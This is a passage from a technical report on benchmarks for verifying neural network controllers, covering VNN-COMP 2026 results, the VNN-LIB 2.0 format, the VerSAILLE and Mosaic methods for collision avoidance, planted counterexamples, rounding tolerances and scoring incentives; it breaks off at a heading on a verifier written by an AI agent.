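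The thresholds also make many instances easy, because a random number is seldom very close to the largest or smallest output. According to the description, about half the thresholds should lie within the range of outputs, where a counterexample always exists, and half of the remaining instances should also be false. About three-quarters of the instances should therefore be false, but only 12 of the 32 were, so the instances in use don't match the description well.

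| Tool | LSNC-ReLU: proofs (of 68) | LSNC-ReLU: counterexamples (of 12) | TLL: proofs (of 20) | TLL: counterexamples (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| SobolBox | – | – | 20 | 12 |
| CORA | – | – | 19 | 12 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 8 | 12 |

Even SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of proving properties, got a perfect score on TLL Verify Bench. This is not surprising in two dimensions, since a grid of a million samples on this square has points only 0.004 apart. Sampling is also unlikely to miss much when the threshold is well clear of the outputs.

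PyRAT settled every TLL instance, including any with millions of parameters, but proved nothing on LSNC-ReLU, whose network has 275 parameters. LSNC-ReLU is clearly hard for reasons other than network size. Its six-dimensional input domain leaves far more room to split than a two-dimensional square does, and its property compares $V$ at two successive states, where the values get closer together near the target.

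## How should nonlinear dynamics and constraints be written into a benchmark?

The cersyve and LSNC-ReLU proposers trained small networks to imitate most of their plants, so the proofs for those plants apply to the imitations. Writing the real equations into the property would avoid this, but for years VNN-COMP's property format, VNN-LIB 1.0, made that impractical. In practice, VNN-LIB 1.0 properties contained little more than limits on single inputs and outputs and comparisons between outputs, which is not enough for even a simple cruise control.

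### Braking distances

A car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let $p$ be the gap in metres, $v$ the closing speed in metres per second, and $a$ the following car's acceleration, which a network chooses once a second. The car can brake at up to 5 m/s². (Teuber and colleagues use this system as their running example, with symbols in place of the numbers.)

Full braking brings the closing speed to zero over a distance of $v^2/10$, so the gap must be larger than that. After one second at acceleration $a$, the gap is $p - v - a/2$ and the closing speed is $v + a$. If the cars are still closing, the same requirement applied to the new state gives

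$$10p > (v+a)^2 + 10v + 5a.$$

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, accelerating at 2 m/s² requires a gap of more than 25.4 metres, holding speed requires more than 20 metres, and full braking requires more than 10 metres. The last figure is the braking distance, so full braking is permitted whenever the car can still avoid a crash.

The condition contains $v^2$ and the product $va$, which multiplies an input of the network by its output. If the cars stop getting closer before the second is up, a different condition applies, $v^2 < -2ap$. The full property therefore combines polynomial conditions using "and" and "or".

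A limit on $a$ alone can't replace it, because the permitted acceleration depends on the state. Suppose the network computes $a = p - 2v$, limited to the range from −5 to 2. At a closing speed of 5, this rule is safe for every gap longer than the braking distance. At a closing speed of 30 and a gap of 91 metres, it accelerates at 2 m/s², even though only nearly full braking could prevent a crash.

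Other systems bring in other functions. The pendulum's equation has a sine, and the speed limit in the unsolved docking benchmark has square roots.

### Moving the condition into the network

Sources differ on whether VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed linear arithmetic constraints. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express them, whereas Roy and colleagues say it had the same arithmetic operations as its successor. Both may be right, because version 1.0 had no formal grammar and each tool accepted its own variant. Either way, benchmark authors learned to keep the property file simple and put everything else into the network file.

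The ml4acopf benchmark is the clearest example. Its networks predict solutions to an optimization problem for power grids, and the property is that a prediction doesn't violate the grid's physical constraints by more than a tolerance. Checking this requires computing squares, sines and cosines, so the proposers attached a second component that computes the size of the violation. The property file then only has to limit that number.

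This keeps the equations exact, but a tool can take part only if it supports every operation in the added component. Four of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 did not enter ml4acopf. Of the 69 instances, α,β-CROWN solved 68, Vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40. The networks also have up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs, so it is unclear from these scores whether the trained part or the physics made the instances difficult.

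LinearizeNN needed a smaller change. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft, and its proposers wanted to replace the controller with simple linear models, each valid in one region of the inputs. The property is that the network's output stays within a band around the linear model:

$$Ax + b + \ell \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; Ax + b + u.$$

The band moves with the input $x$. The format couldn't handle this, so the proposers added a skip connection that copies the input to the end of the network and a linear layer that evaluates the equation there.

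The way an author arranges the layers added to a network can change how hard an instance is to verify without changing its meaning. Suppose a network returns $y = x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the property is $y \le x + 0.1$. A tool that bounds $y$ and the copied $x$ separately has to allow for $y = 1$ together with $x = 0$, so it cannot prove the property. If an added linear layer computes $y - x$, linear bound propagation cancels the two terms and proves the property immediately. In 2026, nine tools, including SobolBox, which only samples, solved all 60 LinearizeNN instances.

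One application in nn4sys, a learned database index, uses a tree of networks in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. The standard form had no convenient way to express this switch, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the tree. A proof about the larger network doesn't apply to the tree. Collision-avoidance systems switch between networks in a similar way.

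Roy and colleagues object to merging files in general, because the verifier then checks a different file from the one that runs on the machine. A merged file also hides that two of its parts are copies of the same network, as with the certificate in cersyve, so a verifier can't easily reuse bounds from one copy for the other.

In a benchmark such as cersyve, the plant is inside the network file, so a reader also can't spot a sign error in the plant's equations by looking at the property file.

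### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, a type system and a precise definition of what each query means. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its parts are consistent.

A query first declares one or more networks, with a type and a shape for every input and output, and then lists assertions about them. The core of the cruise-control query looks like this, leaving out the version line and the limits of the box:

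```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output A real [1]))
(assert (> (* 10.0 X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])))
(assert (>= (+ X[1] A[0]) 0.0))
(assert (<= (* 10.0 X[0])
  (+ (* (+ X[1] A[0]) (+ X[1] A[0]))
     (* 10.0 X[1]) (* 5.0 A[0]))))
```

`X[0]` is the gap, `X[1]` the closing speed and `A[0]` the acceleration. The first assertion restricts the search to states in which full braking still works, and the second restricts it to cases in which the cars are still closing after one second. The third is the negated safety condition. The network file can be the same one that runs in the car.

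The type `real` explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers. An author who wants a guarantee about the rounded calculations has to declare a floating-point type such as `float32`. The type checker rejects comparisons between different types.

The grammar's only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it covers only polynomials. Squaring removes the square roots from the docking speed limit but adds an extra "or" and a fourth-degree polynomial. A sine can't be removed this way, but an author could bound it with straight lines. For angles between −1 and 1, $\sin\theta$ is always within 0.06 of $0.9\,\theta$, which shifts the pendulum's next $v$ by at most 0.003. The hand-made controller keeps $v$ below 0.96 where the limit is 1, so it would still pass. A controller that only just meets the limit might fail the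 approximate property while satisfying the real one.

The plant, including its sine term, could also have its own file, with an assertion that its torque input equals the controller's output. Queries over several networks allow this, and a declaration can state that two of the networks are the same, which would suit cersyve's two copies of the certificate. A verifier would have to recognize the link between controller and plant, though, because treating the plant's torque as a free input would add a dimension to split.

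Version 2.0 has no way to refer to a network's derivative, so benchmark authors still have to build the gradient into the network file to express the continuous-time Lyapunov condition that Hyperlyve checks, $\nabla V \cdot f(x) < 0$. Roy and colleagues have received a proposal to add this feature.

Version 2.0 appeared to catch on quickly. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0, and Ladner and colleagues plan to drop version 1.0 in 2027. But a benchmark that also exists in version 1.0 can't depend on features new to 2.0. Only four sets, all in the extended track, existed in version 2.0 alone. CORA entered the two based on ACAS Xu but not the nonlinear one, so tools may be adopting the new features at different speeds.

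### A proof about the plant and a query about the network

Even if a format allows polynomials, an author must still work out which polynomials express the safety condition. A page of algebra is enough for cruise control, but deriving the condition for aircraft is harder. VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, takes the condition from an existing safety proof.

That proof is about a control envelope, which an engineer writes as a set of permitted actions for each state. It doesn't involve a network. In the cruise-control example, the car may always brake fully, may hold its speed if one condition holds, and may choose any other acceleration within its limits if another condition holds. A program picks any permitted action, lets the cars move for at most $T$ seconds, and repeats this any number of times. The engineer proves that the gap stays positive whichever permitted actions the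 program picks.

The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with physical motion, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks it. The proof works by induction, so it needs an invariant. With the numbers above, a suitable invariant is that the gap is positive and, if the cars are closing, also longer than $v^2/10$. Every permitted action preserves this invariant, and full braking is always permitted, so the car always has a safe action available.

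A second tool, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula $P(x, a)$ that is true only if the envelope permits action $a$ in state $x$. With $I(x)$ for the invariant and $\pi$ for the network, the query is to find a state $x$ with

$$I(x) \;\text{ and not }\; P(x, \pi(x)).$$

If the verifier returns unsat, the network picks a permitted action in every state of the invariant. Every trajectory under the network is then also a possible trajectory under the envelope. The earlier proof showed that all of those are safe, so the network is safe for unlimited time.

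The query contains no equations of motion because the proof already accounts for them. It also needs no learned certificate or approximate model of the plant. The differential equations hold at every moment, so the guarantee covers the time between control steps, which a discrete-time benchmark like cersyve leaves out.

The meaning of a sat answer depends on the system. In the cruise-control example, an action that breaks the condition for a full second makes a crash unavoidable. For other systems, the envelope may exclude harmless actions, in which case a sat answer shows only that the network left the envelope.

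The theorem also lets an engineer restrict all variables to the ranges on which the network was trained. The guarantee then covers only trajectories that stay within those ranges. For example, a following car that drops far enough behind would leave its range. Proofs in cersyve have the same gap, since they apply only while the system stays inside the box.

### How Mosaic splits the query

When Teuber and colleagues developed VerSAILLE, the usual verifiers for ReLU networks could handle only linear constraints in a fixed format. They also developed Mosaic, which breaks a polynomial query into pieces that such a verifier can handle.

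1. **Add linear approximations.** Take the braking condition $p \ge v^2/10$ for speeds from 0 to 100. A crude approximation requires a gap of at least 250 up to a speed of 50 and at least 1,000 above it. Any state that meets these limits also meets the real condition. Mosaic adds such approximations to the query and keeps the original polynomial next to them.
2. **Divide the input space into tiles.** Within a tile, the same linear conditions on the inputs hold throughout. Each tile becomes one linear query, with a list of all the outputs that would be unsafe there.
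3. **Find possible counterexamples.** A linear verifier, nnenum, searches each tile. When it finds a violation, it also returns the whole linear region around it, in which the network is just an affine map.
4. **Check them against the real condition.** A solver for polynomial arithmetic looks for a true violation in that region. If there is none, the approximation caused the alarm, and Mosaic discards the region.

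At a speed of 60, the real braking distance is 360, but the approximation gives 1,000. States with a gap between 360 and 1,000 at that speed can raise false alarms in the third step, which the fourth step removes.

The tiles keep the verifier from analyzing the same inputs again for each set of unsafe outputs, which would happen under a simpler method that turned every combination of conditions into its own query. Mosaic produced 19,000 queries in the collision-avoidance study. The simpler method could have produced up to 39 trillion, though nobody tried to run them. The cruise-control query needed only 20 tiles with one choice of approximation.

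Mosaic is complete for polynomial conditions and piecewise linear networks. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, and existing algorithms can decide any polynomial condition on each one. These algorithms can be extremely slow with many variables, but the fourth step has only one variable per network input, regardless of the number of neurons. Encoding the whole network for the polynomial solver would add variables for every neuron. The algorithms can't handle conditions that contain a sine, because sine is not a polynomial.

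On cruise control, the implementation took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove a network safe or list all its counterexample regions. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It did very well in tests, and only verification revealed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### Collision avoidance over the full range of level flight

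The largest study is of the VerticalCAS networks, each of which has 270 ReLU neurons. Teuber and colleagues checked them against an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for this kind of system in 2017. The check covers every relative height up to 8,000 feet, every vertical speed of the ownship up to 100 feet per second, and every time from 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near-collision, with the intruder flying level. The queries contain up to 112 different conditions.

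There is one network for each previous advisory. The analysis left out "clear of conflict", which leaves eight.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Total time (hours) | Counterexample regions | Time to the first (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
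| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

The eight runs took about 28 hours in total on a laptop processor, most of it spent listing every counterexample region. A benchmark instance needs only one counterexample, and the first appeared after 2 to 83 minutes.

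In one counterexample, the pilot has been climbing on the system's advice when the network switches to advising a descent. A near-collision follows six seconds later, although a different advisory would have avoided it.

For the "do not climb" network, the linear approximations produced only false alarms, and the result would have been unknown without the exact check in Mosaic's fourth step.

Proving two of the networks safe doesn't prove the whole system safe, because another network takes over when the advisory changes, and it may be one of the six that failed. The proofs also assume that the intruder flies level. A partial search with climbing and descending intruders found counterexamples for the two "safe" networks as well. Because the intruder's vertical speed is fixed at zero, the analysis covers the full range of the other variables but only a zero-volume slice of the complete state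 space.

These results may be compatible with Julian and Kochenderfer's safety proof for level intruders, despite seeming to conflict with it. They followed encounters forward from 40 seconds out, while checking every state in an invariant includes states that such an encounter might never reach. Some of the 49,428 regions may therefore be harmless in practice, but the study doesn't show how many.

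A network of 270 neurons is tiny by the standards of image verification, but similar work on safety for unlimited time had not gone beyond about 30 neurons when Teuber and colleagues published in 2024.

### The nonlinear cruise-control set of 2026

The extended track of VNN-COMP 2026 included adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026, which has one network and 50 instances of about 100 seconds each and exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues had no description of the set when they published their report. The name suggests conditions like the braking distance above, and the set may well come from the VerSAILLE example, since Roy and colleagues thank Samuel Teuber for help with the new format. It is unclear whether the instances cover the network's whole domain or only parts of it.

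| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| n2v | 23 | 16 | 39 |
| NNV | 18 | 1 | 19 |

Three general-purpose verifiers solved nearly everything, so nonlinear conditions are no longer the obstacle they were in 2024, at least for this network. The other eight tools have no result. α,β-CROWN's 34 proofs and the 17 counterexamples of Vibecheck and PyRAT add up to 51, so their results must conflict on at least one instance, but none of them received a penalty. That instance may be so close to the limit that the result depends on rounding.

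This set distinguishes mid-ranked tools better than LinearizeNN, on which nine tools solved everything and most of the others did badly. It also has a good mix of true and false properties, whereas every property in the monotonic ACAS Xu set is false.

### The shortage of safe controllers

Teuber and colleagues want to try their method on more systems, but they say that too few neural controllers are safe for unlimited time. In their own results, six of eight collision-avoidance networks and an airship controller failed. Training usually rewards good average performance, which a small region of failures hardly affects. Most controllers from ordinary training would therefore give a benchmark only false properties, which a good attack can disprove.

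One solution is to keep training until a verifier finds a proof, as cersyve does for its certificates, but this tends to produce networks that are easy to verify.

Because Mosaic lists every counterexample region, a proposer could also exclude those regions from the query, and the property would hold everywhere else. But there are at least 5,259 of them, so the query would be unwieldy and would mean little to an engineer.

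For cruise control, a proposer could also cap the network's output. Braking harder never makes the car less safe in this example, so the controller could apply the smaller of the network's acceleration and a piecewise linear limit that lies below the permitted acceleration. A few extra ReLU neurons can compute this minimum exactly, and the controller is then safe however badly the training went. But a verifier could prove the property from the cap alone, without bounding the trained part of the network.

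## How can a benchmark tell right answers from wrong and strong verifiers from weak?

Anyone can check the counterexample that comes with a sat answer, but unsat answers usually include nothing to check. VNN-COMP therefore settles disagreements between tools by checking the counterexample. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers rerun the network on the claimed counterexample and ignore the output that the tool reported. If no tool produces a valid counterexample, every unsat answer counts as correct.

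An unsound tool can therefore earn points for a proof it doesn't have. This probably happened in 2026 on cGAN, a set of 21 instances about image-generating networks. SobolBox, which only samples, received credit for nine proofs there, one more than any other tool. It also received penalties for two wrong answers. The ninth property may well be true, but probably nobody has proved it.

Controller benchmarks also offer few chances to check one tool's results against another's. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything on LSNC-ReLU, and they use similar methods.

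### Instances with known verdicts

One remedy is to build instances whose verdicts the proposer already knows. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains 60 instances, some with counterexamples that the proposers hid from standard attacks. If a tool answers unsat on an instance with a hidden counterexample, the proposers can show that the answer is wrong. SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39.

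SAT ReLU has known verdicts in both directions. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random logical formulas, half of which have a solution, and turned each into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The inputs $x_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and stand for true-or-false variables. One encoding that fits the description is

$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_{\text{clauses}} \max(0,\, 1 - s), \qquad y_2 = \sum_i \big[\max(0, x_i) - \max(0, 2x_i - 1)\big],$$

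where $s$ adds up $x_i$ for each plain variable in the clause and $1 - x_i$ for each negated one. The query asks for an input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. The first condition requires every clause to hold, and the second requires every input to be exactly 0 or 1.

No assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". But at $a = b = 0.5$ every clause has $s = 1$, so $y_1$ is 1, and only the second output, which is also 1, rules the point out. A verifier has to split the problem to establish this. Four tools, including both leaders, solved all 100 instances in 2026.

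Both ideas could work for controllers. For example, a benchmark designer could plant a fault in the one-variable certificate $V(x) = |x| - 1$ from the cersyve discussion, with $0.5x$ as the next state. Three extra ReLU neurons can add a spike to $V$ at 0.3 that is 0.001 wide and 1 high. The state 0.6 is still in the certified set, but it moves to 0.3, where $V$ is now 0.3, so forward invariance fails. Away from the spike, the gradient of $V$ is unchanged, so it does not help an attack find the fault.

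About one random start in 10,000 still reveals this fault, because a fault is hard to hide in a single dimension. In six dimensions, a pocket that spans a twentieth of every range fills only one part in 64 million of the state space. A hand-built spike also needs weights in the thousands, which a tool could look for, so it would be better to train the fault into the network.

For true properties, a proposer can start with a controller simple enough to solve on paper. With the hand-made controller, the largest next value of $v$ from any state in the pendulum's slanted set is 0.9579, so "at most 0.96" is true and "at most 0.95" is false. The proposer can move the threshold as close to 0.9579 as the test requires.

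Checking a grid of states can determine the right answer for a trained controller with two state variables, if there is a guaranteed limit on how fast the network's output changes. Suppose the torque changes by at most 1 per unit of angle and 0.5 per unit of speed. In a 1,000 by 1,000 grid over the pendulum's rectangle, every state is within about 0.001 in angle and 0.004 in speed of a grid point, so the largest sampled torque is within about 0.003 of the true maximum. With six state variables, an equally fine grid would need $10^{18}$ points.

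VNN-COMP doesn't yet use known verdicts in its scoring. If every tool missed a planted counterexample and answered unsat, they would all get full points. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using the known verdicts.

### Proofs that a second program can check

The organisers' longer-term goal is to require a checkable proof with every unsat answer. For a controller with few inputs, the proof can consist of just the boxes into which the verifier divided the domain and the slopes it used for its linear bounds. A second, much smaller program then confirms that the boxes cover the domain and recomputes one bound per box. The proof for the pendulum's torque limit consists of two boxes and a few slopes.

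Large proofs would produce long files. The run with 1.1 billion subproblems described earlier would need about a gigabyte just to record which axis the verifier cut each time, at one byte per cut, and storing the slopes would take far more. The checker would also have to repeat much of the work. But it would not need to be fast and could use careful arithmetic, and people would have to trust only the checker, not a large verifier running on a GPU.

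### The wrong answers of 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 recorded 1,135 incorrect results in its regular track.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, above all sentence classification (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classification (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classification (54), malware (2), ACAS Xu (1), cersyve (1) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
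| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools had none. These numbers overstate how often tools "prove" false properties, because they also include invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate's total comes largely from a late bug in how it wrote counterexamples.

SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU were useful because they revealed errors in α,β-CROWN, CORA and SuperSimple, which had no recorded errors on any other benchmark.

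ACT gave 200 unsat answers for the vision transformers, and nobody could refute them. On the distribution-shift set, which tests a digit classifier on distorted images, ACT proved all 64 true properties but got seven of the eight false ones wrong. The published counts don't show whether those seven errors were unsat answers or invalid counterexamples. If they were unsat answers, ACT's perfect score on the transformers deserves less trust.

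### Margins close to zero

Some disagreements arise because tools and the reference program sometimes round their calculations differently, so a counterexample that passes in one may narrowly fail in the other. Earlier competitions allowed a small violation of any constraint. This tolerance could make a true property false, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

The 2026 rule allows no tolerance on the input and a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output. Suppose a property limits the pendulum's torque, and a counterexample needs a torque of at least 1.5. One tool answers unsat, and another submits a state as a counterexample.

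| Submitted state | Torque in the reference run | Sat answer | Unsat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the box | 1.50001 | Correct, 10 points | Wrong, −150 |
| Inside the box | 1.49995 | Correct with tolerance, 10 points | Keeps its 10 points |
| Inside the box | 1.4990 | Wrong, −150 | Keeps its 10 points |
| Speed of 4.00001, outside the box | 1.6 | Wrong, −150 | Keeps its 10 points |

In the second row, both contradictory answers still earn full points, but the near miss no longer counts as evidence against the proof. This probably explains why nobody was penalized for the conflicting results on the nonlinear cruise-control set.

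The first row isn't entirely safe either, because the reference run also rounds. It could compute a torque of 1.50001 for a network whose exact output never reaches 1.5. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this and pin the software versions so that borderline results are at least reproducible.

The rule can accept false counterexamples in stability benchmarks, where the margin shrinks to zero at the target. Let the next state be $0.9x$ and $V(x) = |x|$, so that $V$ falls by $0.1|x|$ at each step. A real counterexample is a state where $V$ doesn't fall. At $x = 0.0005$ it falls by 0.00005, which is within the tolerance, so a tool could submit this state and earn 10 points although the property is true. The same holds for every state within 0.001 of the target, or within about 0.023 if $V(x) = x^2$. The proposer therefore has to exclude a region around the target that extends beyond these states,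 which removes some of the hardest states from the benchmark.

Because the tolerance is absolute, the scale of the output matters too. Multiplying the output by 100 leaves the property unchanged but shrinks the exploitable region for $V(x) = |x|$ from 0.001 to 0.00001. It also makes the rounding errors 100 times larger, so a proposer can't scale the output up indefinitely.

Safety certificates have a milder version of the problem. When the controller acts very often, the state barely moves in one step, so $V$ barely changes, and the margin at the edge of the certified set can be tiny even for a very safe system.

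### What rounding does to the deployed code

Even an exact verdict on the ONNX file doesn't guarantee how the code on the machine will behave, because the file doesn't fix details such as the order of additions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the SoftSign function, $x/(|x|+1)$, which mathematically never decreases as $x$ grows. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at $x = 15$ and 0.93749994 at the slightly larger input 15.0000029. A proof that a controller never lowers its output as an input rises could fail in the same way.

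NeuroCodeBench 2.0, by Manino and colleagues, contains 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They know the correct verdict for every program, either from how they built it or from checking every possible input. Checking every input is feasible for a function of one 32-bit number, which has only about four billion possible values, but a state with two such numbers has more than $10^{19}$.

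In tests, eight software verifiers, which analyse program code including its rounding, gave a correct verdict on an average of 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They couldn't reliably handle more than one network layer at a time. Supplying code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference.

Bit-exact verification of a whole controller is therefore not yet practical with these tools, let alone over its entire state space. A more workable approach is to prove the property with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error, for example by proving a torque limit of 1.499 instead of 1.5. Some network verifiers also account for rounding themselves. PyRAT's developers promise this for runs on a CPU. They used a CPU in the 2025 competition, according to Kaulen and colleagues, but in 2026 PyRAT ran on hardware with a GPU.

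NeuroCodeBench also shows that a benchmark can change the tools it measures. After its first version came out, most of the software verifiers improved greatly between 2023 and 2024.

### Making and choosing harder instances

ReluSplitter makes existing instances harder without changing their verdicts. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built it to rewrite a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the network computes the same function. The description doesn't give the formula, but the identity

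$$z = c + \max(0, z - c) - \max(0, c - z)$$

shows how this is possible. In the pendulum's small ball, the input to one neuron stays between 1.035 and 1.065, so the neuron is stable. With $c = 1.05$, two neurons replace it, and both switch inside the ball.

The 2026 set has 120 instances, some original and some rewritten, drawn from ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, while PyRAT solved 94 and n2v only 33. The set can therefore distinguish between mid-ranked verifiers but not between the top ones.

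For controllers, the method could turn a network whose verdict is known from algebra into a larger one with the same verdict. The larger network might be harder to verify only at first, though, because each new neuron switches only where $z = c$. Once a verifier has cut the domain into small boxes, the neuron is stable in most of them. A tool could also detect the pairs and merge them.

Another option is to measure how difficult each task is and select tasks across the range. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, did this for the Challenging Certified Training set. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of these 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (5%) timed out, though the rate reached 14% for one network. For each network, he then selected two tasks that finished within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds,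 three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out.

With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the resulting 60 instances, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20, so a stronger verifier could still score higher. Like the filtered image sets, this set deliberately contains far more hard tasks than a random sample would, but here a reader could correct for this if the proposer published the size of each category. The set's main weakness is that its definition of "hard" is based on only one verifier.

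This would suit cersyve well. Its training runs produced certificates that took from half a second to 43 minutes to prove, so a proposer could choose some from across that range.

### A deliberately simple baseline

Kaulen also wrote SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits, partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy. If SuperSimple solves nearly everything in a set, the set is of little use for comparing better tools.

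| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple: proofs | SuperSimple: counterexamples | Leaders: proofs | Leaders: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 150 | 120 | 29 | 121 | 29 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 38 | 139 | 47 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 14 | 1 | 59 | 1 |
| cersyve | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | 0 | 0 | 68 | 12 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 12 |

The malware set is clearly too easy. SuperSimple did much worse on the control sets, as expected of a tool that bounds a wide domain in a single pass. But its zeros on the last two sets may be technical failures. SobolBox found all 12 TLL counterexamples by sampling, so an attack that misses all of them probably didn't run properly.

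SuperSimple is also a poor guide to whether a control set separates good tools. It solved only a quarter of LinearizeNN, which makes the set look hard, but nine other tools solved all of it. Almost any tool that splits the input will do well on that set. A fairer baseline for controllers would repeatedly halve the input box along its longest edge and apply plain linear bounds until time runs out.

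### What the scoring rewards

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. Suppose a tool has searched for a counterexample without success and is tempted to answer unsat without a proof. If the property is true with probability $p$, guessing pays on average when

$$10\,p - 150\,(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{15}{16} \approx 94\%.$$

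This strictness seems justified because guessing would have scored very well on the control sets. In cersyve, simple attacks find all six counterexamples and the other six properties are true, so a tool that ran those attacks and guessed that the remaining properties held would have had a perfect score without proving anything. On LSNC-ReLU, NNV found nine of the 12 counterexamples and scored 11.2 out of 100. If it had answered unsat on everything else, it would have gained 680 raw points for correct guesses, lost 450 for three wrong ones, and scored 40 out of 100.

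By the same calculation, guessing loses points once more than one in 16 of the properties that survive the attacks is false. For a control set with 30 true properties, three hidden counterexamples would be enough to deter guessing.

The competition weights every benchmark equally, so one cersyve instance counts 90 times as much as one of the 1,080 sentence-classification instances. This gives small control sets more influence, but it also makes errors on them very damaging to a tool's score. A tool with 11 correct answers and one wrong one on cersyve gets −40 points, which the competition turns into a score of 0.

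Once a verifier's total on a benchmark falls below zero, further errors carry no extra penalty. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers but lost only its points on two benchmarks. If it had answered "unknown" each time, it would have gained about 140 points overall and overtaken PyRAT for third place. Lower rankings can also change easily. In 2025, NNV and nnenum swapped places when Kaulen and colleagues tried another way of scoring.

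The participants vote on which benchmarks count. A set enters the regular track if at least half of them vote for it, and any other set with at least one vote goes into the extended track. Teams that entered tools also proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team. Teams have little reason to vote for a set their tool can't read, though it is hard to see who else would propose and choose the benchmarks. ARCH-COMP chooses its benchmarks by consensus, and Sasaki and colleagues concede that the compromises needed to reach it may favour some tools.

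### One long proof under a six-hour cap

Two of the 2026 benchmarks, LinearizeNN (15 hours) and ml4acopf (11.5 hours), exceeded the six-hour cap on total time limits. Ladner and colleagues don't explain why, and the cap seems to be more flexible than the rules suggest. There is good reason for a cap, because the listed limits add up to 147.5 hours per tool and the organisers pay for the computers.

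The cap suits local robustness, where six hours cover hundreds of photographs. It suits a proof over a whole domain much less well. The larger quadrotor proof described earlier took α,β-CROWN 29 hours with its best method. Even as the only instance in its benchmark, it would time out for every tool, and a tool that had proved 99.9% of the domain would score the same as one that crashed at the start. (Mosaic's hours-long runs would fit, but hardly more than one to a benchmark.)

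A proposer can split the domain into 64 boxes, each scored separately and limited to five and a half minutes. But a tool can't use time left over from an easy box on a hard one. It might finish 63 easy boxes in seconds, fail on the hard one, and still score 98%.

Awarding points for the proved share of the domain has similar dangers:

- Much of a domain may require nothing. For the planar quadrotor, the certified set fills 1% of the box, so a tool could earn 99% of the credit by showing that the other states lie outside it. With an empty certified set, it could earn everything.
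- The hardest states may have almost no volume, like the small core around the target in a stability proof.
- The proved share can't guarantee safety, because a trajectory may pass through the states that are left.
- Nobody can check the claim. A tool could list boxes that it has not really proved, and samples would rarely expose it.

Counting only the certified set would fix the first problem, and checkable proofs would fix the last. The other two are harder to fix, so it seems better to publish the proved share without awarding points for it.

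Stability problems allow a more meaningful kind of partial credit. If $V$ decreases throughout the sublevel set $V < \rho$ and the next state stays in the box, then the same is true of every smaller sublevel set. A proposer could therefore offer several instances with thresholds such as $0.25\rho$, $0.5\rho$ and $\rho$. A tool that solves only the first has still proved that the system converges from every state in a smaller region (up to whatever core the query leaves out). This doesn't carry over directly to safety certificates like cersyve's, because a valid certificate need not be invariant at any threshold other than zero.

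### A verifier written by an AI agent

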